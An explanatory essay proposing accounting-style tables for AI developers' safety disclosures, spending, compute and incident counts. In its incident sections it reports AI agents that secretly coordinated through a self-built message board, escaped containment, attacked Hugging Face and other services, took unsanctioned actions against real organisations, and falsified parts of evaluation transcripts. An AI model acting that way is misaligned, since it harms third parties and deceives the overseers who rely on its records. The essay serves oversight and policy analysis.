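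Google DeepMind and xAI call their versions model cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published in February, gives essential information about a model that Gemini 4 has since surpassed. Google also publishes longer reports on tests under its safety framework. In the report for Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of possible harm "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) groups severe risks into malicious use and loss of control. It is dated 20 August 2025, six weeks after xAI released the model.

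Such delays were common in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that one was "forthcoming", and had still not published it a week later. Critics found the card thin when it appeared. Fortune described Meta's card for Llama 4 as similar in length and detail. OpenAI issued no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model".

### Safety frameworks

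Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a typical structure. It identifies the levels of ability at which a model could pose severe risks without extra safeguards, explains how the company will detect when a model has reached them, and describes the safeguards to prepare. Google DeepMind has published four versions, in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026.

Like an accounting standard, a framework contains rules rather than results, but changes to the rules affect how readers should interpret the results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies twice a year, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models came close to danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies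 retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Suppose a developer promises in January to pause if a model reaches a certain threshold, drops the promise in June, and builds such a model in September without pausing. It has still followed its own framework all year. When statisticians change a definition, they publish the affected figures under both the old and new definitions. A developer that did the same would have to disclose that its decision not to pause met the June rule but broke the January one.

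### Risk reports

Anthropic published its second full risk report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report covers February to 15 July. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) gives the interval between reports as three to six months.

The report covers "Model 2", an internal model more capable than Mythos 5 that Anthropic has no plans to release. A system card would not have covered it, because Anthropic publishes those when it releases a model. Anthropic also raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings.

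A disclosure about biological weapons may be more serious. Anthropic uses automatic filters, called classifiers, to block answers that could help somebody build such a weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic had not yet noticed the gap when it published its February risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a cybersecurity blog, describes how the company then revised its earlier rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons.

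An asset account would record this revision as a reappraisal. Without that entry, a reader comparing the two reports might conclude that the danger arose in the summer.

A risk report consists mostly of argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) supports its conclusions about sabotage with numbered claims on subjects such as experience with earlier models and the incentives that training creates. An outsider can dispute those claims but cannot find errors in them by checking the arithmetic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report's argument that Anthropic's models posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim.

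### Incident reports

Developers report incidents less regularly. In summer 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three security incidents, or one for every 47,002 runs. This figure lacks details that the Office of Representative Casar, a member of Congress, requested in a letter. The office asked which period, models and types of test the runs covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there were no other incidents. It also asked which of the events the company had disclosed to governments, affected parties or the public.

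A September report from Anthropic (2026) covers a clear period, describing people who abused its models between December 2025 and August 2026. But it presents selected cases rather than a total, so a rise from two cases in one report to four in the next would not show that misuse had doubled. OpenAI also publishes regular reports on malicious uses that it has disrupted.

### The five developers compared

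The table below compares the documents of five developers. It includes a February responsibility update in which Google (2026) describes its testing and safeguards in general terms. The table uses "none known" instead of "none" because the documents are long and developers revise them often, so it may miss some disclosures.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
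| Unit | Model; company in risk reports | Model | Model; company in general update | Model | Model |
| Period | Set by releases; about five months in latest risk report | Set by releases | Set by releases | Set by releases | Set by releases |
| Internal models | Yes, in risk reports | Timing of outside tests only | Rules in framework; no results known | None known | None known |
| Incident counts | Three, in one review of test runs | Cases; no regular total known | None known | None known | None known |
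| Safety spending | None known | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Earlier results restated | One risk rating; corrections to cards | Revisions to card | Cards "may be updated" | None known | None known |
| Outside check | METR review of part of a risk report; outside testing | Outside testing, some of it paid | Outside testing, some of it paid | Some outside testing | None known |

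Anthropic discloses the most, largely because of its risk reports. The entry for OpenAI's internal models comes from its answers to the Future of Life Institute, where OpenAI said that outside testers finished their work only after "some period of broad internal use". The tests therefore finished too late to prevent any harm from the models during that period.

### Which accounting properties are missing

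System cards do not cover a whole company, as a financial statement does, and developers decide which models need a card. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it decided that the model fell outside the category that required one, a category OpenAI had defined itself. Anthropic's risk report comes closer to covering the whole company because it includes models that customers never see.

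The reporting dates don't match either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 appeared on 28 May, 12 days before the one for Fable 5. The latest risk report covers the period up to 15 July, but the half-year in Anthropic's prospectus ended on 30 June, so the risk report's period would include a security failure on 7 July while the revenue figures would stop a week before it. A bridge table could account for the two-week difference, but only if Anthropic dated and counted each incident.

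None of these documents is known to have an opening balance that matches an earlier closing balance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, relies on an assessment that Fable 5 posed "very low alignment risk". Three weeks later, the risk report rated the company's misalignment risk "low". The two ratings may be consistent, because the first concerns one model and the second also covers Model 2. But the ratings alone don't show how much of the change came from a new model, better testing or a reassessment of an old model, which an account would record in separate rows.

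The lack of a defined unit makes this harder to fix, because nobody can measure the difference between "low" and "very low" or tell whether two developers mean the same thing by either term. The Future of Life Institute wants companies to attach numbers to the thresholds in their frameworks. That would help, but a number based on a weak estimate of harm may only look precise.

Safety scores need a fixed reference level to be comparable over time, and developers provide one only in part. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol and reports that Astra responds more safely to difficult requests. Suppose Sol fails 4% of a test and Astra fails 2%. Suppose also that the next system card uses a harder test, on which Astra fails 10% and its successor 5%. Because Astra was run on both tests, a compiler can link them and infer that the failure rate halved twice,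 even though the rate reported for each new model rose from 2% to 5%. Statisticians link price indices in much the same way when the basket of goods changes. The method works only if the developer retests the old model and the two tests measure roughly the same thing.

Tests can also become saturated, meaning that models already score close to the maximum. The blog post on the August risk report says this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research. A condition account based on those tests would show no change even if the next model were much more capable.

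Developers do best at publishing revisions. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 corrects a mislabelled chart and the reported setting at which the model performed best on one benchmark. But none of the five developers is known to publish a figure for total safety spending or to say which work it would include. Checks that draw on independent sources are also rare. METR's review of the February report used non-public material, but Anthropic supplied it.

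### What the law requires, and who sees it

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made some of this reporting mandatory. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and review it every year. With each new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators.

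Two other kinds of report go only to the state, and California's public records law does not apply to them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

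The summary on internal use is the closest thing in American law to a regular safety filing. Developers submit it on a schedule rather than with each product release, and it covers models that may never be released to the public. But the law does not prescribe a table or common units, so officials may not be able to compare different developers' summaries.

SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. The theft of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A risk is catastrophic only if a single event could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack that cost hospitals $400 million but hurt nobody would probably not qualify. A safety account with a lower threshold would therefore need data beyond the reports California collects.

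From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report that aggregates incidents and conceals who reported them. Aggregation may not conceal much because there are so few developers. For example, if the report shows two incidents, a developer that reported one knows that a competitor reported the other.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers above the same revenue threshold to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, equal to about 16 minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. From 2028 it will also require annual independent audits of large developers, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois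 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The EU relies more on confidential reporting. The AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and following a voluntary code of practice is one way to meet them. Under the code, developers send a report on each such model to the European Commission's AI Office and update it at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. They must publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They have five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of a model, even if nobody is injured. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

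Governments will therefore soon have more regular information than the public does. That may be enough for a regulator deciding whether to intervene, but it is much less useful to customers and insurers, who cannot use a table that governments don't publish.

### What the indices measure

Outsiders have scored developers on what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which range from the sources of training data to the effects of a model after release. A company receives a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, while Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36.

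Part of the fall probably comes from changes in method. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) acknowledges that the compilers changed the indicators that year and made several of them harder to meet. They also added four companies, including xAI. But some of the decline is real. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing it used for training, but did not do so in 2025.

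Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into the exercise. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), Google, OpenAI and Meta prepared their own, while the compilers had to prepare those for Anthropic and xAI.

The Future of Life Institute tries to grade safety as well as disclosure in its index. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators within an area. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

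| | Transparency Index, change from 2024 to 2025 | Safety Index, overall | Safety Index, information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −5 points | C+ (2.66) | B+ |
| OpenAI | −14 points | C (2.28) | B− |
| Google | −6 points | C (2.01) | B− |
| Meta | −29 points | D+ (1.32) | D+ |
| xAI | New in 2025 | F (0.65) | D |

(The institute prints OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its table and as a C+ in its text, which is a fair warning about reading much into the letters.)

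Even the information-sharing grade measures more than disclosure, because it also takes account of a company's lobbying on AI laws and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. The institute also acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, cannot verify companies' claims, and has difficulty telling poor disclosure from poor practice. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not return the survey. Reviewers also criticised it over sexual images of minors produced by its chatbot, so the missing survey was not the only reason for the fall, but the grade does not show how much each contributed.

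eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs. A developer that revealed a serious gap in its safeguards would deserve credit for transparency, and a developer with a better model might score worse because it had published nothing. The indices are good at showing that a company has stopped disclosing something. They are much weaker evidence about whether its models have become more dangerous.

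### Why developers withhold details

Anthropic says it removed text from a risk report issued under the current version of its safety framework because some details would help people misuse its models and others are commercially sensitive enough to outweigh any public benefit from disclosing them. TechNet, an industry group that represents Google among others, raised similar objections to SB 53, arguing that disclosure could expose trade secrets and magnify security weaknesses.

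Security is a strong reason to withhold descriptions of weaknesses but a weaker reason to withhold totals. An explanation of how to get past a filter would help an attacker, but the attacker would learn little from a table showing that a developer began the year with seven known weaknesses, found twelve more, fixed fifteen and ended with four. If the table showed a single open weakness in the biological filters, an attacker might learn where to look. The developer could then merge categories or delay publication until it had fixed the problem. The public learned about the missing filters on contractors' chats in August, four months after the gap had closed.

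The commercial argument is harder to judge from outside. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, but IBM sells mainly to other businesses and does not compete to build the most capable model. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mostly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. If so, secrecy is less of a commercial necessity than developers suggest. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from their public documents, but they must explain the nature of the redaction and keep the unredacted text for five years.

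OpenAI has objected that a patchwork of state rules would slow innovation without making anyone safer, but in 2026 it endorsed Illinois's bill and called for a "common baseline" among states. A standard set of tables would help with the patchwork, because a developer could prepare the figures once and send them to every regulator.

Outside reviewers can check some of the redactions. For its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) gave METR all the redacted text and asked whether the cuts were appropriate. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praises the company for revealing alarming things in the August 2026 report that it did not have to disclose, on the assumption that the company is "not silently omitting the worst of it". Reviewers who see the redacted text can judge what Anthropic cut, but they need access to its internal records to find out what it never put in the report.

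## Counting what a developer spends on safety

None of the five developers seems to publish a total for safety spending, although that total should be the easiest part of a safety account to check, because the money is already in the company's audited expenses. The SEEA counterpart is the environmental protection account, which includes spending based on its purpose. Compilers have argued for years about what belongs in that account, and some of their answers could apply to a safety account.

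### What counts as safety work

An AI version of the United Nations' test for environmental spending might count work as safety work if its primary purpose is to prevent, detect or limit misuse, loss of control, serious accidents or security failures.

De la Fuente and Pizarro (2025), in *Primary and secondary purpose*, a draft for the current SEEA revision, prefer to judge an activity's purpose by its "technical nature", meaning its inputs, process and output. They trust stated intentions less, and would use actual effects only as a last resort because nobody can observe them until afterwards. They also want compilers to agree on lists of typical activities instead of judging every transaction separately. This approach suits an account of AI developers' spending, because developers have an interest in describing their work as safety.

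The compiler should classify individual projects rather than whole departments, because the same research methods can serve both safety and product work. Interpretability research, for example, studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. A project that uses these methods to build a detector for deception is safety work, while one that uses them to find out why a model is bad at arithmetic, and then fixes it, is product work.

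Training is harder to classify. A model that reliably follows instructions is less likely to do something its developer has forbidden, and customers will also pay more for it. One training run produces both benefits, and invoices don't separate the cost of one from the cost of the other, so the compiler should call this joint work.

Misuse filters are mostly easy to classify as safety spending. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents will also refuse some harmless chemistry questions, so it makes the product slightly worse, and it is plainly safety work by its technical nature. A filter against distillation also protects revenue, so it is joint work. The cost of misuse filters is harder to find, because much of it may be recorded under serving customers rather than research.

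Every software company pays for cybersecurity, whether or not it has a dangerous model to protect. For such cases, De la Fuente and Pizarro suggest counting only the extra cost. In their example, the environmental part of an electric car's cost is the amount above the cost of an equivalent petrol car. By the same method, if a developer spends $300 million on security and a similar company without frontier models would spend $200 million, the safety part is $100 million. But the $200 million has to be estimated, because the similar company is hypothetical. Reporting all security spending in a separate row requires less guesswork.

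Evaluations required by law should count as safety work even if the developer's only motive is to avoid a fine. The tests are the same with or without the law. If spending were classified by motive, a new testing law could make safety spending appear to fall. The cost of preparing the paperwork should have its own row, as in the new environmental classification, which has a class for general administration.

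Grants to outsiders can be counted twice. If a developer gives a university $20 million for safety research and both report it as spending, the total is $40 million for $20 million of research. The United Nations' *Environmental Activity Accounts* describes tables that identify who financed the spending, which helps to avoid this. *Environmental protection expenditures* reports that Austria's accounts cover both an organisation's own protection work and the services it buys from others. A safety account could likewise have separate rows for internal work, purchases such as outside evaluations, and grants.

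### One budget at 4%, 19% or 22%

Suppose a developer spends $10,000 million on research in a year, and records its security spending there too. A compiler sorts the projects into three layers:

| Layer | Spending ($ million) | Running total ($ million) | Running total as share of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work mainly for safety | 400 | 400 | 4% |
| Joint work | 1,500 | 1,900 | 19% |
| Security | 300 | 2,200 | 22% |

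The developer can announce that 22% of its research spending goes to safety while a critic puts the figure at 4%. Both figures are correct, and readers need the table to see why they differ.

Which developer looks better can also depend on the definition. Suppose a rival with the same research budget spends $700 million mainly on safety, $600 million on joint work and $200 million on security. The rival is ahead on the narrow definition, by 7% to 4%, but behind when joint work is included, by 13% to 19%. A reader who has all three layers can see that the rival does more dedicated safety work and less joint work, which also improves the product.

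Reporting the layers separately also makes relabelling visible. If the first developer moves $300 million of existing projects from joint work to the top row, its narrow share rises from 4% to 7% even though its researchers' work has not changed. But the joint row falls by the same $300 million, and the combined figure stays at 19%. The developer should record the move as a reclassification, as in an asset account.

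Counting part of the joint work would produce a single figure, but that figure would then depend on the percentage chosen rather than on how safety work is defined. Governments use this method for development aid. Under a system called the Rio markers, they score each project by whether an environmental theme is absent, significant or the main objective, and the EU then counts 0%, 40% or 100% of the budget. Counting 40% of the developer's joint work would add $600 million to the $400 million in the top row, for a share of 10%. Counting 20% would give 7%. Nobody has evidence that either 40% or 20% is right for AI.

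De la Fuente and Pizarro illustrate the problem with six invented expenditures of 10 each. Recording only those with a primary environmental purpose gives a total of 40. Splitting each one among its purposes gives 60. If the compiler instead records secondary purposes at full value in another table, the two tables add up to 70, more than the 60 spent, because one expenditure appears under two headings. They prefer splitting where the data permit, but expect statistical offices will seldom have enough detail about companies. A developer has that detail, but it would also be choosing its own splits, so it would do better to put each project in one layer at full cost and publish any split as a supplement.

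### Compute as another unit

Computing power is such a large expense for frontier developers that it deserves its own table. Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so one percent of it is about $100 million. A table in physical units would also stay comparable when chip prices change, as timber accounts in cubic metres do when timber prices change.

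There is no standard method for measuring how much compute goes to safety. The closest proposal, in Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), is meant to verify whether companies have slowed their work on more capable AI. A company would log the hours, chip type, owner, code and data for every job on its chips. It would convert the hours to a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, and sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. It would then publish each group's share of the total, perhaps every two weeks, along with the conversion ratios, an error estimate and descriptions of randomly chosen projects. A third party would check the results.

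Dean and Larsen give this example of a disclosure:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Research that does not improve capabilities | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Even here the safety share depends on the denominator. Research that does not improve capabilities uses 4% of all compute, but 5.9% of research compute (4 ÷ 68). Adding the classifiers brings the share to 8% of all compute, or 8.6% of the compute in use. A developer that publishes a share should therefore also publish the total used to calculate it.

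This boundary is much stricter than the SEEA's. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, so all the joint work in the earlier example would count as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather overcount capabilities work than undercount it. That makes sense for a limit on capabilities research, because companies would have strong reason to label it as something else. But Westover and Sheffield also treat work that uses little compute as negligible, which a safety account cannot do. A team of well-paid researchers who use few chips would barely appear in the compute table but might account for much of the money in the top layer.

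Dean and Larsen doubt that their basic method would withstand determined cheating. Two of the loopholes that worry them most can arise without any intent to deceive. A company may use computing that its own logs don't record, or it may misclassify capabilities work. A developer might, for instance, pay a contractor to produce training data on the contractor's chips. Epoch AI describes a related gap in existing regulation. When the EU drafted its AI Act, initial training on large amounts of data took 90–99% of a model's training compute. Developers now use a good deal of compute for distillation, artificial training data and later rounds of training, which the rules often leave out. Leaving the same items out of a safety account would reduce the total compute counted and inflate safety's share of it.

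With extra checks, Dean and Larsen think they could limit the error to about 6% even if companies were trying to cheat. That would be accurate enough for their purpose, since in their example a slowdown cuts capabilities work from 66% of compute to 20%. But if they mean 6% of all compute, the error is bigger than the 4% for other research, and the method could not show whether a developer had doubled or halved its safety work.

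The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, guidance from an industry body that represents leading developers, sets a different boundary. It recommends leaving out both abandoned model versions and calculations that chips repeat only to save memory. It treats a safety filter as separate from the chat model if the developer trained the two separately. It also accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%.

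These exclusions are reasonable for the forum's purpose of estimating how capable a finished model is, and so which rules should apply to it. Abandoned experiments add little to the finished model, and a regulator might want to leave safety tests out of the compute count so that careful developers don't reach a threshold sooner. But a company pays for its failed experiments, so a spending account has to include them. Suppose a developer uses 30 units of compute to train the models it keeps, 65 on versions it abandons and 5 on safety research. Safety research is 5% of the total, but 14% (5 ÷ 35) if the developer leaves out the abandoned versions. Logging chip-hours avoids this problem because failed experiments use chip-hours too.

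### What an hour of computing costs

To add compute to salaries in one table, a developer has to put a price on the use of its own chips. Suppose its safety researchers use 2 million chip-hours in a year. Each hour costs the company $1.50 in depreciation, electricity and upkeep. Renting a similar chip for an hour would cost $2.50, and customers would have paid $6 for the answers the chip could have produced in that time. The compute for safety work then cost $3 million, $5 million or $12 million, depending on which price the developer uses.

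Only the $3 million can be reconciled with the income statement, which records what the company paid. The highest price has some merit because it measures what the company gave up, but the SEEA's rule for firms' internal work also supports the $3 million. That rule should also apply to free computing that a developer gives to outside researchers, since list prices would make the gift look larger than the expense.

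Valuing compute at cost makes companies harder to compare. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the computing a developer uses from the computing it owns, and notes that some developers mostly rent. A renter's costs include the cloud company's profit. In the example, a renter would report $5 million for the same tests that cost an owner $3 million, so both should also publish the chip-hours.

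Old chips also distort the figures. Once a company has written off a chip's purchase price, running it costs little more than electricity and space, so a safety team that gets only old chips would seem to cost very little. Counting hours instead would overstate the team's share of computing power. If the team gets 100,000 hours on old chips while everyone else gets 900,000 hours on chips four times as fast, it has 10% of the hours but only 2.7% of the computing power (25,000 ÷ 925,000, measured in fast-chip hours).

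### What developers have said about safety's share

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety compute in July 2023, when it set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people and committed "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". It did not define the terms of that promise, and it disbanded the team less than a year later.

Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never came close to receiving the promised 20%. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One source said nobody had specified how to calculate the 20%, so it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*,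 a summary of a 2026 article in The New Yorker, puts the team's share at 1% to 2%, often on the oldest hardware.

The promise mixed up a stock (the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023) and a flow (the use of compute over four years). If the stock was 100 chips, the team would have 20 of them throughout the four years on the generous reading and five on the other. Neither number would grow with the company. Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year. If its chips had multiplied at that rate, it would have had 2,700 in the fourth year, and it could have kept its promise by giving the team 20, or 0.7% of them.

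OpenAI also broke up a later group, its mission alignment team, and gave the members other roles (Ropek, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, February 2026). Reorganizations like this make headcount an awkward unit. A table of staff by team would show all the members leaving safety work, even if some continued it elsewhere in the company. A table of hours spent on safety projects would be more accurate, but no developer seems to publish one regularly.

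Another figure of 20% appeared in August 2026. OpenAI had paused some frontier training and said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute needs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Because the 20% is added to the compute for other work, monitoring's share of the total is smaller. If a job needs 100 chip-hours and monitoring adds 20, monitoring accounts for 20 of the 120, or about 17%. That share would apply to all of OpenAI's computing only if OpenAI monitored all of it in this way.

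Anthropic has come closest to publishing a row for a safety account. The compute measure it released in September put safety's share at 6%. The figure covers the week of 13–20 July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. One week is a short period for a company that trains models in bursts, because a big training run could lower the share the next week even if the company did just as much safety work. The report also cites Anthropic's warning that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the share does not measure the company's whole safety effort. That is a fair point, and the company could address it by publishing what it spends on safety researchers.

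### When spending rises because the danger has

The objection to any spending table is that it measures effort, which can increase because risks have grown. OpenAI's new monitoring may be well worth the cost, but the company is not necessarily safer now than when it thought it didn't need the monitoring.

If safety spending rises by $200 million, a breakdown should show readers whether the money went on research, testing, routine monitoring or repairs after an incident. Readers also need to know how much activity the spending covered, because a developer whose AI agents do twice as much work will spend about twice as much on monitoring them, even if it watches each one no more closely. A breakdown of costs can't show whether the monitoring caught anything, so readers also need to see counts of incidents and unresolved problems alongside the spending.

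A spending table is still useful for checking promises and noticing cuts. If OpenAI had published regular figures using a fixed definition, its Superalignment researchers would not have had to speak anonymously to a reporter to show that they had received too little.

The effect of extra safety compute also depends on where it comes from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. If the extra compute comes from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates. If it comes from capabilities research, they arrive later and safety researchers have more time to prepare. Two developers could therefore both raise safety from 4% to 10% of compute with quite different effects, and readers could see the difference only if the table also covered all other uses of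 compute.

Gan finds that, in one scenario, early safety spending at customers' expense could cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. These numbers depend on an assumption about how much safety knowledge a given amount of compute produces, which a spending table cannot show.

Gan also mentions a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to require developers to use a minimum share of their compute for transparent safety research. Such a rule would give developers a much stronger reason to relabel other work as safety research. A 10% minimum on the broadest definition would also require nothing new from the developer in the earlier example, which already reports 22%. A regulator that wanted a minimum should count only work done mainly for safety, and should read a random sample of the projects, as Dean and Larsen suggest for the disclosures they propose.

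## Counting incidents, unresolved problems and test results

The results of safety spending belong in separate tables, though they are all harder to count than the trees in an environmental account. Incidents are flows. Open findings, which are recorded but unresolved safety problems, are a stock, like standing timber. Test results resemble the bird counts in a condition account.

### One attack or 700

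The July attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it is to say what one incident is. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that work through a task on their own, to attempt a cybersecurity test. It meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them made contact through a message board they had set up themselves, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. According to TechSpot, the campaign also compromised accounts on four other services. The size of the event depends on the unit:

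| What a compiler counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Campaigns | 1 |
| Services affected | 5 |
| Agents that joined the attack | about 700 |
| Agents on the message board | about 1,200 |
| Messages and files they posted | over 70,000 |

Counting each agent as an incident would reflect that 700 attackers are more alarming than one, but it would also make it seem that OpenAI's controls had failed 700 separate times. The agents did not act independently. One became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted these often passed parts of the work on to others. Keeping the agents apart might have prevented the whole episode.

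Epidemiologists count an outbreak once and count the cases within it separately. A safety account could do the same, with one row for each connected episode and columns for the agents involved, the organisations affected and the harm done. The Hugging Face attack would then count as one incident with about 700 agents and five victims.

The compiler still has to decide where an episode begins and ends. OpenAI set the dates for METR's investigation, 26 June to 13 July. It did not cover earlier incidents during training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. A developer could report all this as one large incident or as several smaller ones. A reasonable rule is to group events if one led to another or if the same fix would have prevented both. Whatever the rule, the developer should publish its grouping so that outsiders can regroup the events.

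Even the raw numbers are approximate, partly because AI agents, unlike trees in a forest survey, can alter the records. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, although only on a small scale. METR also had so much material that it left much of the reading to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable.

### Which events count

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a smaller incident in the same month. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on seven models, with internet access on and the developers' filters against cyber misuse off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI adds that the 19 "were not separate incidents". A compiler could correctly enter 1, 10 or 19, depending on whether the account counts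 incidents, runs or actions.

Definitions vary too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls actions unsanctioned if they went beyond the intended scope of the evaluation. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases so far, includes an event if an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. California's legal definition, which depends largely on death, injury or enormous damage, might well exclude both July incidents.

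None of these definitions covers all four kinds of harm in the safety account. METR's definition leaves out a criminal's use of a model to attack a hospital, because the model did what its user wanted. It also leaves out the theft of a model by human hackers. The account would therefore need a separate definition for each kind of harm, and probably a separate table.

It would also need a column for causes. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complains in Scientific American that people have lumped together this year's incidents, which involved different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, a mistake connected Anthropic's and Meta's models to the internet, and AISI gave its agents access on purpose. Martin thinks the shared failure was a lack of monitoring. If so, failures with three different causes may need the same repair, and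 a bare count of incidents wouldn't show that.

### Incidents per what?

A count of incidents means little without a measure of how much activity could have produced them. In AISI's test, agents overstepped in 8% of all runs. The rate was 21% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 (9 of 43 runs), 3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (1 of 35) and zero for the other five models (44 runs in total). The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

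The choice of denominator can greatly change an incident rate. Anthropic first found three incidents in about 141,000 test runs that might have had internet access, or one per 47,000 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth, found in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no more incidents of similar or worse severity. Four in 481 million is one in 120 million, more than 2,500 times lower than the first rate. The rate fell without Claude becoming any safer, because most of the extra transcripts came from work in which such an incident was never likely. The 141,000 runs are therefore the better denominator.

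For agents in everyday use, hours of operation are a better base than runs, because a run may last a minute or a week. If a developer has 4 incidents in 20 million agent-hours and then 6 in 60 million, the rate halves from 0.2 to 0.1 per million hours, but the number of incidents rises by two. The account should therefore print both the count and the rate. A rate per hour also depends on how fast the model works. If a model becomes twice as fast and misbehaves as often per job as before, its hourly rate doubles. Misuse needs a different base, perhaps the number of conversations or accounts.

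Incidents also surface late. When Anthropic disclosed the first three on 30 July, the earliest dated from April, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August. A table published in the spring would have shown zero incidents for January to March, when the correct figure is at least one. Each incident therefore needs two dates, one for the event and one for its discovery, and the compiler has to revise the figures for earlier quarters. Recent quarters will nearly always look better than they should because people have had less time to find the incidents in them.

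### A quarter of open findings

A stock of open findings can follow the same identity as the timber account. Here is an invented quarter for one developer, split by severity:

| | Severe | Moderate | Minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 4 | 12 | 24 | 40 |
| New | +6 | +9 | +10 | +25 |
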